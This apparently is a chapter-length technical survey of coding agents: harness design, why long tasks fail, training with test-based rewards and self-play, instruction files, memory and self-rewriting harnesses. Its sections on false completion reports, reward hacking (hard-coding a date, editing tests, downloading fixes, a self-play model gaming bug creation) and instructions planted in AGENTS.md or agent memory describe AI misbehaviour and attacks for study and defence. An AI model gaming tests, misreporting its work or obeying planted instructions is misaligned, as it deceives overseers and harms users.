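The harness did matter for some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with the Qwen model whose responses it cut off, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. Costs varied more than success rates. One model cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a forty-fold difference in tokens per solved task between harnesses whose success rates were at most 8 points apart.

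These results are compatible because the studies compared different kinds of harness. Wong and colleagues compared SWE-agent, an early research system, with a harness they had tuned extensively, while Liu and Han compared three mature products. A model can fail many tasks if its harness runs out of space, offers unfamiliar tools or drops a half-finished response. Once a harness handles those things well, further work on it seems to affect cost more than the success rate, though gains of 2 points could be too small to distinguish from noise.

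### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step independently has a 99% chance of success, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. Without any corrections, the agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing the task. If it catches and repairs nine in ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

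*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to calculate the length of task an agent can complete half the time. If p is the chance of success at each step, that length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which comes to 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore allows tasks ten times as long, though it would hardly show up in a test of short tasks.

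Among other things, the independence assumption ignores that mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, a task that needs no planning. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the history, the models made more errors in later steps, even when scored only on the latest addition. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

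A check can also contain the same mistake as the work it checks. If an agent misreads the date "04/05" when writing code, it will repeat the mistake in its test, and the test will pass. A test suite that catches nine in ten careless slips may catch none of these errors.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. If the error rate is 0.1% per step on half the tasks and 1.9% on the other half, the average is still 1%, but 53% of runs now get through 100 steps. Runs on the hard tasks mostly fail early, so the failure rate among the remaining runs falls over time, even though it never changes within any one task.

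That possibility matters for a debate about how well agents recover from errors. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. He inferred that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data behind both views can't show whether the rate falls within a task, because they compare tasks of different lengths, and a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent fall. Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish the two explanations.

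Transcripts offer more direct evidence of how agents recover from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) read failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model. They found that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake than to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled when the environment gave them no clear feedback.

### How runs break down

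A misread request is often the hardest failure for an agent to detect from inside the loop. In the date-parser issue, an invoice "appears" as due on 5 April. An agent could take this as a display problem and change only the invoice page, leaving the wrong date in the database. The page would look right and the agent's new test would pass, but the customer would still get a payment reminder a month early. More steps wouldn't help, because they would all rest on the same misreading. The agent would have to ask the maintainer, or she would have to notice the mistake in review.

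An agent that understood a request correctly can still fail to follow it after losing context. Suppose the maintainer wrote in a comment that nobody should alter existing invoices. If the harness drops that comment when it compresses the history, the agent may later run a script to correct every stored date, unless someone has written a permission rule that blocks the command. Keeping the full history can also cause failures, because the context window fills up. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a harness with a window of only 20,480 tokens. One kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results but left the task and the conversation intact, and it warned the model when the model was repeating itself. The same model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. With a window of 262,144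 tokens, the gap nearly closed. Lewis tested the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the warnings contributed.

An agent may also report that it has finished when it hasn't. It might run the tests, make one last edit, and then write that all tests pass. Vats and Golev found that the harness affects how often agents accept bad work. They ran the same two models on 50 tasks in each of three harnesses. In OpenHands, the agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of the 100 attempts. This never happened in Goose or OpenCode, although those agents often failed in other ways, such as giving up or running out of time. A harness can prevent the simplest false reports by blocking the final message until the tests have run on the latest version of the code.

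Parallel agents can each do their job correctly and still break the program. For example, one agent may change the date parser to require a country while another, on a separate branch, builds a sales report that calls the parser without one. Each branch passes its own tests, and the two merge without a conflict because the agents edited different files, but the sales report fails the first time someone opens it. If the agents share a single copy of the code, they can also overwrite each other's edits. Fan and colleagues' harness prevents this by blocking changes to a file that has been modified since the agent last read it. For separate branches, the safeguard is to merge them one at a time and rerun all the tests on the combined code.

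## How agents are trained in runnable software environments

A harness lets a model search, edit and test code, but the model chooses when to do each, and it learns much of that judgement in training. Published source code is poor training data for this because a repository preserves the finished change but leaves out most of the mistakes made before it. Developers therefore have the model practise in runnable copies of real projects. They build many executable tasks, train the model to imitate successful attempts, and then have it attempt tasks itself, rewarding it based on the test results.

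### Making the tasks

An old version of a repository is easy to download but often hard to run. A five-year-old version of the date-parser project may need a particular version of Python and a dozen libraries from the same year. One wrong version can make tests fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. SWE-Gym is an early collection of 2,438 Python tasks from real issues in 11 projects. Researchers configured each task's software by hand and gave each task its own container, an isolated package that holds the project and everything it needs to run. Yuan, Wu and colleagues report in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) that the containers take up about 6 TB.

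Many code changes have no associated issue, which limits the supply of tasks that depend on one. R2E-Gym avoids this limit by starting from commits. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how R2E-Gym automatically derives a problem description from each code change and generates tests to go with it. This produced more than 8,000 tasks.

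SWE-smith creates training tasks by having a language model insert bugs into working code. The bug makes some previously passing tests fail, and the original code serves as the known fix. The collection has about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, and because many tasks share a container, it needs only 295 GB of storage. Bugs in code that no test covers are useless for training, so Han and colleagues first recorded which functions each test exercises and inserted bugs only in those functions. In 25 repositories, this raised the share of usable tasks from 35% to 51%.

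Real issues have a variety that inserted bugs may lack, so *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automated the collection of real ones. It started with 29.5 million GitHub pull requests and filtered them through a series of requirements.

| Requirement | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Contains tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also links to an issue | 805,598 |
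| Comes from a repository with enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 |
| Runs, and the human fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 |
| Has a clear issue text, in the judgement of three language models | 33,049 |
| Gives the same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

Only 7% of the candidates remained after the attempt to run them. To set up each repository, an agent explores it, tries to install the software and corrects its own scripts until the tests run. With one try per repository, it succeeded for about one in five. More tries would raise that rate. On 103 tasks with a known correct set-up, an agent with the same underlying model reproduced the set-up 27% of the time in one attempt and 63% of the time within ten. The agent's model calls cost about $1,900 for all 21,692 repositories, but building and checking the candidates took about 26,400 hours of machine time.

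The finished tasks cover 20 programming languages. Some tasks are faulty; for example, a test may call a function by a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to label such problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks within three attempts, but only 4% of a similar sample with problem labels. An agent that trains on faulty tasks sometimes loses reward for correct fixes. Badertdinov and colleagues did not train an agent on the collection, so how much this harms training remains an open question.

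### Imitating successful attempts

Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts the tasks, and the developers keep the trajectories that end with passing tests. They then train the student model to be more likely to produce the teacher's action aₜ at each step, given the history hₜ. Training reduces the sum of −log π(aₜ | hₜ) over the steps, where π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the student gives to that action. The student learns the format of tool calls and routines such as reproducing a fault before editing.

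A trajectory that passes the tests can still be a poor example. The teacher may have opened the same file four times or made edits that it later discarded, and the student will learn to do the same. Han and colleagues therefore had their teachers, Claude and MiniMax 2.5, propose several actions at each step. A checking program with access to the hidden tests and the location of the inserted bug picked the most useful one. A second pass removed steps that made no difference to the result. They trained two students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, which have about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Compared with fine-tuning on unedited successes, training on the resulting trajectories raised Qwen3-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33.6% to 37.8% and Qwen3-30B's from 56.4% to 59.2%. The students also produced 21% and 29% less text, respectively. The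 checking program needs the bug's location, which is easy to provide when the developers inserted the bug themselves.

A more basic limit of imitation is that the student trains on histories produced by a better model, so after making its own mistake it faces a situation its training seldom covered. The student also learns the conventions of the teacher's harness, which helps explain why some models do worse in a different harness. Training the student on its own attempts directly addresses the first problem.

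### Tests as the reward

For reinforcement learning, the model typically attempts each task several times in fresh copies of the project, and the tests usually give an attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then reinforces the better-than-average attempts and discourages the worse ones. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), measures "better than average" with the group-relative advantage:

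Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ is the group's mean reward, and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the runs.

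| Attempts that pass, of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

This is why task difficulty has to suit the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10%, and 8% when p is 1%. A task the model solves 99% of the time is as wasteful as one it solves 1% of the time. In a test of seven models on 300 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, the best model solved 33% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and the weakest solved 14%. Most tasks in a new collection may therefore give a model no signal at first.

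The right task difficulty also changes as the model improves. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drop every group of attempts at a task in which all passed or all failed, and put the task back in the pool. They give hard tasks more chances than easy ones because a later version of the model may solve the hard ones.

Alibaba researchers have built a longer cycle around the same idea. In *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), they found that training a model on all kinds of tasks together raised its overall score but worsened its results in some categories. They then trained three copies of the model, one on services and data, one on user-facing applications, and one on systems and tooling. After a round of reinforcement learning, they measured again which tasks each copy could solve, fine-tuned it on its own successful trajectories, and chose new tasks of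 suitable difficulty. Finally, they used the three copies to teach a single model. The process didn't require solutions from a stronger model.

Both groups also change the formula slightly, comparing each attempt with the average of the others and not dividing by the standard deviation. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, a success then gets +0.86 and a failure −0.29, which is the same three-to-one ratio on a smaller scale.

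Running attempts takes most of the computing, because a single attempt can take dozens of steps. A standard training run by Wei and colleagues used 512 graphics processors, of which 448 generated attempts and 64 updated the model. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, preparing the containers added about 90 seconds per attempt. They replaced containers with a lighter form of isolation that took 24 seconds and about 5% of the storage, and models trained this way scored about the same.

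### Credit within a long attempt

The group-relative advantage applies to a whole attempt. If a successful run took 80 steps, training makes all 80 more likely, including a search that found nothing useful and an edit that the agent later reversed. If another run finds the right function, repairs three of four failing tests and then stops, training makes all of its steps less likely. Over enough attempts, useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, so these errors in crediting individual steps partly cancel, but each extra attempt takes a lot of compute.

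An agent that passes the tests also earns the same reward whether it took 20 steps or 200. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, training with rewards based only on test results lengthened the average run on SWE-bench Verified from 80 steps to 114.

Cui and colleagues' own method, SWE-MILE, rewards progress along the way. It gives every moment of a run a score called a potential, and each step earns the change in potential that it causes:

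Φ = 0.05·N + 0.2·V, and rₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

N measures how much of the relevant code the agent has found. It is the average score of the relevant files, where a file scores 0 if the agent hasn't come across it, 0.2 if its name has appeared in a search result, and 1 if the agent has read it. V measures the state of the tests. It is the share of initially failing tests that now pass, with a penalty if the agent has broken any tests that used to pass. The penalty is 0.1 plus half the share of previously passing tests that the agent has broken.

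Suppose the date-parser fix involves two files and two failing tests, and a search has already listed both files. Opening one file raises its count from 0.2 to 1, which raises N by 0.4 and earns a reward of 0.02. An edit that makes one of the failing tests pass raises V by 0.5 and earns 0.10, or about 0.08 if it also breaks one of 200 other tests. Because only changes count, an agent that breaks a test and repairs it loses and regains the same amount, and rereading a file earns nothing. Training adds these step rewards to the advantage of the whole attempt. It also passes a fraction of each reward back to earlier steps, since a good edit usually depends on the search before it.

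SWE-MILE gets the test results by repeating each edit in a second copy of the project and running the tests there while the agent continues working. This added only about two seconds to the average attempt. However, the method requires a list of relevant files, which often comes from the human fix, so an agent with a different but valid solution will miss part of that small reward.

SWE-TRACE, a system by Han and colleagues, uses a written rubric to help set the reward. For each issue, one model lists what a good attempt should do, such as which functions to look at, what kind of edit to make, and how many steps are reasonable. A second model uses this rubric to score the finished trajectory, giving a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is (1 − m)s for a failed attempt and m + (1 − m)s for a passing one, where m is a fixed number between one half and one. If m is 0.8, failures earn between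 0 and 0.2 and passes between 0.8 and 1, so a failure can never earn more than a pass.

The rubric doesn't assign credit to individual steps during training, although Han and colleagues call it a process reward. Its main benefit is that it can rank attempts when all of them fail. The risk is that, on the hardest tasks, a slight difference in the second model's scores can have as much influence as the tests have elsewhere. Suppose eight attempts fail, and the second model scores four of them 0.5 and four 0.6. Their rewards are 0.10 and 0.12, and after division by the tiny standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four attempts had passed the tests and four had failed.

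### One model that creates and repairs bugs

Self-play removes the need for a prepared collection of tasks. In a method that Wei and colleagues released in December 2025, one model alternates between two roles. It receives a container with a project and its dependencies installed, but no issues and no instructions for running the tests.

In its first role, the model works out how to run the tests and then breaks the code. In the date-parser project, it might delete the code that handles country settings from two files. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage, so that the bug resembles one the project's own tests missed. A program then confirms that the tests passed before, that some now fail, and that restoring each changed file on its own makes at least one failing test pass. This last check rules out changes that have nothing to do with the bug.

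In its second role, the model gets the broken code and the missing tests, which take the place of a written issue. It typically attempts a repair eight times, and earns +1 when every test passes and −1 otherwise. Failed repairs become new tasks because they contain the kind of mistakes the model itself makes.

The reward for creating a bug depends on s, the share of the model's eight repair attempts that succeed. A bug earns −1 if it fails the checks and −0.8 if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, which gives 0.78 if one attempt succeeds and 0.10 if four do. The best target is a bug that the model repairs about 20% of the time, because all eight attempts are too likely to fail on a harder bug.

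Surprisingly, the results were nearly as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally instead of using this careful reward. They suspect that the model learns little about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number, and that tasks of the wrong difficulty waste attempts without doing harm. The kind of bug mattered more. When simply asked to insert bugs, the model mostly changed single lines, such as a 0 to a 1, and learned the least. It did better when instructed to remove substantial pieces of code, and best when it also reversed past changes from the project's history. Creating new bugs throughout the training also worked better than training only on repairs of bugs saved from earlier runs.

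### How much the training adds

The table gives the gains in percentage points. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified except in the last row, which uses SWE-Bench Pro V2.

| Method | Base model | Training tasks | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reward (Yuan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on 5,000 successes | 1,600 from SWE-smith | The fine-tuned model, 7.8% | +4.6 |
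| Rubrics (Han and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Inserted bugs | Test reward only, 36.2% | +2.7 |
| Rubrics (Han and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | Inserted bugs | Test reward only, 61.1% | +2.4 |
| Milestones (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,952 from SWE-rebench V2 | Test reward only, 58.2% | +5.6 |
| Self-play (Wei and colleagues) | Code World Model, 32B, before reinforcement learning | Bugs made by the model | The base model | +10.4 |
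| Three specialised copies (Zhao and colleagues) | A 27B model | Chosen from about 32,000 | The base model, 81.6% | +4.6 |

Self-play appears far ahead only because its baseline is the model before training. Measured the same way, the gain with milestones was 10.2 points, from 53.6% to 63.8%. Wei and colleagues ran a fairer test of self-play, comparing it with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same containers but gave the model human-written issues and tests. Self-play stayed ahead throughout training on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and on the latter it gained 7.8 points over the base model. This is good evidence that self-made bugs can replace human task descriptions at this scale. The result falls well short of the "superintelligent" agents in the paper's title, and the model had already learned from a lot of human code before self-play began.

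Each rubric gain is small enough to be partly luck, since Wei and colleagues put the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about two points. But Cui and colleagues, using their own version of the method and a different judge, also found that rubrics added 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro over test rewards alone. Four results of nearly the same size are more convincing than any one of them. For the 4B model, reinforcement learning with test rewards alone lowered the score from 37.8% after fine-tuning to 36.2%, so most of the rubric's gain made up for that loss.

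The evidence for milestones is stronger, because Cui and colleagues averaged four attempts per task and saw a similar gain on SWE-Bench Pro, from 33.9% to 39.3%. When they removed only the step rewards, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 59.4%, so those rewards account for most of the improvement. The average run also dropped back to 82 steps. For every method, they reported the score of the best version saved during training, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high but doesn't necessarily favour one method over another.

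Comparing rows is a poor way to judge the methods, because the base models differ so much. Yuan and colleagues' 7B model finished at 12.4%, far below where Qwen3.5-9B started. Most of that difference comes from work the base models' developers had already done.

### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward. Suppose the only test for the date-parser bug checks that a British customer's "04/05/2026" becomes 4 May. Seven attempts to repair the parser fail on some detail, while an eighth passes by adding a line that returns 4 May for exactly that text. The eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Shortcuts therefore get the largest advantage on tasks the model can't yet solve properly. Training then makes the same trick more likely, even though the parser still has the bug for every other date.

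An agent can get a reward without solving the task if the tests are weak. It can also edit the tests, or find the real fix in the project's history or on the internet. In Liu and Han's runs with internet access, agents often downloaded the fix. Those runs were an evaluation, so they don't show how fast training would have reinforced this behavior. But a training run that gave the same access and scored agents only on tests would have rewarded every downloaded fix that passed.

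One by one, developers block the known ways to cheat. Wei and colleagues delete the project's history before the repair begins and restore the original test files before scoring, so the agent's edits to them have no effect. Cui and colleagues' harness reverses any change to protected test files and penalises the agent for trying. Developers also commonly cut off internet access and score attempts with tests that the agent never sees.

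These measures don't help when a wrong fix passes the tests without cheating. Running the project's whole test suite catches some of these fixes, and removing tasks whose tests check too little avoids others. The second model can also use a rubric to mark down a fix that changes the wrong function, but the agent may then learn to write trajectories that merely look good to that model. Han and colleagues limit this risk by ranking every passing attempt above every failing one, although a wrong fix that passes then also ranks above every failing attempt.

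Another problem with self-play is that the model could cheat when it creates bugs. Wei and colleagues note that it could insert code that fails at random, then scramble the rest of the project so that nobody can find it. Repairs would succeed at exactly the rate that earns the bug creator the most reward, but the model would learn nothing from attempting them. The researchers present this as a theoretical possibility and recommend stopping self-play well before the model has mastered the game. They also recommend using many real repositories, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one narrow trick.

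### What public papers can't show about the closed laboratories

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and the best commercial agents score far higher. Cui and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 79.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 63.8% and 39.3% for their own 9B model. The difference could come from the size of the model, its earlier training, the number and quality of the tasks, the rewards or the harness. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their models' scores but don't describe the training in comparable detail, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributes.

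The public results also don't show which methods still help at that level. A method that adds ten points for a model that solves half the tasks may add nothing for one that solves nearly all of them. Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing this, since their model started above 80% and still gained several points. Their result is for one 27B model and doesn't show whether milestones, rubrics or self-play would do as well from the same starting point.

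The missing details also matter to people who use the agents. A lab that rewards only passing tests will probably get a different agent from one that also rewards readable code or honest reports of failure, even if the two agents score the same on a benchmark. Outsiders can't tell how many shortcuts training rewarded before anyone noticed. Some of the resulting habits may have spread to public models, because researchers such as Han and colleagues use trajectories from Claude as training data.

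## How agents improve after training

After training, a model's weights (its internal numbers) normally stay fixed until the lab releases another version. The model also keeps nothing between calls, so an agent that fixed a date parser on Monday starts Tuesday's task in the same repository without anything it found on Monday, unless a person or the harness saved it.

When people say that an agent "learns and improves" with use, they may mean that the text it reads has changed, that its harness has changed, or that its developer has retrained the model.

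| | What is stored | What triggers an update | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Instruction files, skills, notes on earlier attempts | A person edits a file, or the agent finishes a task | Until someone edits or deletes it | It goes out of date, records a wrong lesson, or contains an attacker's instructions |
| Harness | Program code for tools, prompts and the order of steps | Tests of a modified version | Until a later version replaces it | It suits the benchmark better than real work |
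| Weights | The model's internal numbers | The developer retrains on users' reactions | Until the next version of the model | Training rewards whatever users accept, and nobody can find and delete a single bad lesson |

### Instruction files and skills

An AGENTS.md file is a page of instructions in a repository, which the harness adds to the model's input in every session. CLAUDE.md is the equivalent for Claude Code. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory, because developers write down the architecture, test commands and conventions once and don't have to repeat them. The files can be very short, such as the 21-line one in a Python library for bioinformatics. A skill contains similar instructions for one kind of job, such as publishing a release, and the agent opens it only when that job comes up.

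Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents. They built 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had added such a file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. The researchers also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of older GitHub issues.

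Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate on the 138 tasks by an average of 2.4 points, and the generated files lowered it by 2 points. On SWE-bench Lite, the generated files lowered it by half a point. All three differences could easily be due to chance, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs rose about 19% with the developers' files and 20–23% with the generated ones.

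The agents acted on the instructions. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. The least useful part of the instruction files was the repository overview, which most of them contained. With an overview, agents needed at least as many steps to reach the first file that needed changing as they did without one.

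*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, running each task three times under each of three conditions: no instructions, the whole AGENTS.md file, or a set of wiki pages the agent could open when needed, which is close to how skills work. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no instructions, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with the wiki pages. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, in the same order.

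Khatri's experiment had too few tasks to rule out a useful effect. He calculates that it would miss even a 30-point difference 43% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. His analysis of the near misses is more informative than the scores. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but left a bug in it. In another, the task required renewing login tokens before they expired, but the agent renewed them only after a request had failed. Both were engineering mistakes that knowing more about the repository would hardly have prevented.

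Findings on cost also conflict. Khatri cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files made Codex faster and reduced its output. He suggests that the results differ because the studies used different agents, and that a task informative for one agent may be far too easy or too hard for another. But he describes Gloaguen and colleagues' agents as Claude-based, although they also tested Codex and found that its costs rose.

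The content of the files seems a more likely explanation. One of Khatri's repositories has an AGENTS.md file with a note that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. The result comes from five tasks, so it may be luck, but it makes sense that agents finish sooner when warned about slow tests and take longer when told to test thoroughly.

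Both studies scored the agents with hidden tests, which check what the code does. Many instructions cover other things, such as where to put a new test or which library the team prefers, and a pull request can break all of these and still pass. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which left less for an instruction file to add. The two studies are therefore decent evidence that such a file won't make an agent much more capable, but they provide little evidence on whether it makes the agent's changes easier to accept. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the repository.

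### Memories from earlier attempts

A developer has to maintain an AGENTS.md file by hand or ask an agent to do it. Some harnesses instead extract notes from each run automatically. The method in Ouyang, Yan and colleagues' *ReasoningBank* (2025) works as follows:

1. The harness searches its store for the earlier tasks most similar to the new one and adds their lessons to the model's instructions.
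2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
4. The model writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the details. A success yields strategies to reuse, and a failure yields mistakes to avoid.
5. The harness adds the lessons to the store.

In the date-parser run, the agent changed one caller of the parser but forgot the other until a test failed. A suitable lesson would be "find every caller before changing what a function requires". It leaves out the file names, so it could help in a different project.

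The judge in step 3 is often wrong. On tasks in an online shop, it was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found that accuracy anywhere between 70% and 90% gave similar results. The same may not hold for code, where a wrong fix can look very convincing. Lessons from failures raised the success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, put all the lessons in one growing document, which the model reads in full. Their method, ACE, responds to a failure they call context collapse. An earlier system had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. At one point the model cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy on the next test fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes.

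ACE avoids full rewrites by using the same model in three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector identifies what went right or wrong, and the Curator turns the Reflector's findings into short, separate entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the document and removes duplicates. Each entry also has counters for how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and a file system. After practice on separate training tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score reached 57.2% when the Reflector had no access to the correct answers and relied on signals such as whether the code ran.

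ACE did worse when the feedback was poor. In one experiment, the model labelled items in financial reports and updated its notes without seeing the correct labels, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Software tests usually give better feedback, but weak tests can still cause an agent to save a wrong fix as a good example.

Zhang and colleagues report gains from ACE with three other models. Later work has mostly tried to improve on ACE. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises both its notes and its procedure for writing them. The system reached a higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts. However, its own developers made this comparison, and accuracy on training tasks is a poor predictor of how well notes work on new tasks.

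### Stale memories and planted instructions

Suppose the agent's notes on the date-parser fix include "always pass the customer's country". Six months later, the team decides that each uploaded file must declare its own date order. The note is now wrong, and an agent that follows it could bring back the old bug. ReasoningBank only adds lessons, so this one would stay in the store. ACE's counters could expose it only after it had misled the agent a few times and the agent had recognised the cause.

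*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining instruction files as carefully as configuration, the settings a program depends on. Its examples of neglect include a skill library whose documentation gave three different counts of its contents. One remedy is to save the notes with a hash, a short code computed from the source file they describe. If the file changes, its new hash won't match the saved one, and a program can flag the notes. Someone still has to check whether the notes are wrong, since most edits to a file don't affect most notes about it.

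Malicious text is a more serious problem, because agents follow instruction files so closely. An outside contributor could add the line "send the access keys to this address" to AGENTS.md and hide it among the changes in a long pull request. With automatic memory, an agent might also save instructions from a malicious issue as a lesson, which the harness would then supply to later runs that never read the issue.

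*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 systems, found different approaches to loading instruction files. Hermes scans every file for patterns typical of planted instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds one, but scanning will miss an attack with unfamiliar wording. Gemini CLI checks whether the user trusts the folder. OpenCode can load instructions from a web address, so whoever controls that address can change what the agent reads without touching the repository. A maintainer can add some protection by reviewing changes to instruction files as strictly as changes to code, and by keeping text from strangers out of permanent memory.

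### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A harness is a program, so a coding agent can edit it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical version of this idea in 2003, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove such a thing about a real coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark. (Despite the surnames, this is not the team that developed ACE.) Their algorithm changes the harness but leaves the model alone:

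1. **Archive.** Start a collection of agents with one basic agent, which has a command line and a simple file editor.
2. **Select a parent.** Choose an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few descendants so far.
3. **Modify.** Use the parent's benchmark logs to propose one new feature. The parent then adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** Try the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, try it on 50 more, and test the strongest agents on 200 in total.
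5. **Keep.** Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Then return to step 2.

The numbers in step 4 are for SWE-bench Verified. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on that benchmark rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search produced an editor that could show selected lines and replace a specific piece of text, while the original could only show or replace whole files. It also added a routine that makes several attempts at a task and uses a model to pick the best. Part of the gain therefore probably came from using more computation on each task.

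These are sensible features, but people had already built similar ones into other harnesses, and the starting agent was basic by design. The best agent on SWE-bench matched a good open-source harness and fell short of the best closed ones. The results showed that an automated search can do a fair amount of a harness engineer's work, though slowly, since a single run took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the algorithm. In one, the original agent made all the modifications. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that better coding agents also made better modifications. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, so one poor change made further progress harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

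Selecting agents by their benchmark score also inflates the score, because the highest scorer among dozens of agents will usually have been partly lucky. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. For an agent whose true success rate is 30.7%, the standard error on 50 tasks is √(0.307 × 0.693 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points.

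The improvements were not just luck, however, since they carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The gain was much smaller when the Polyglot agent was tested on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 19.0% in the original harness and 59.5% in the best SWE-bench harness. So much of the gain probably carried over because a better editor is useful on almost any programming task.

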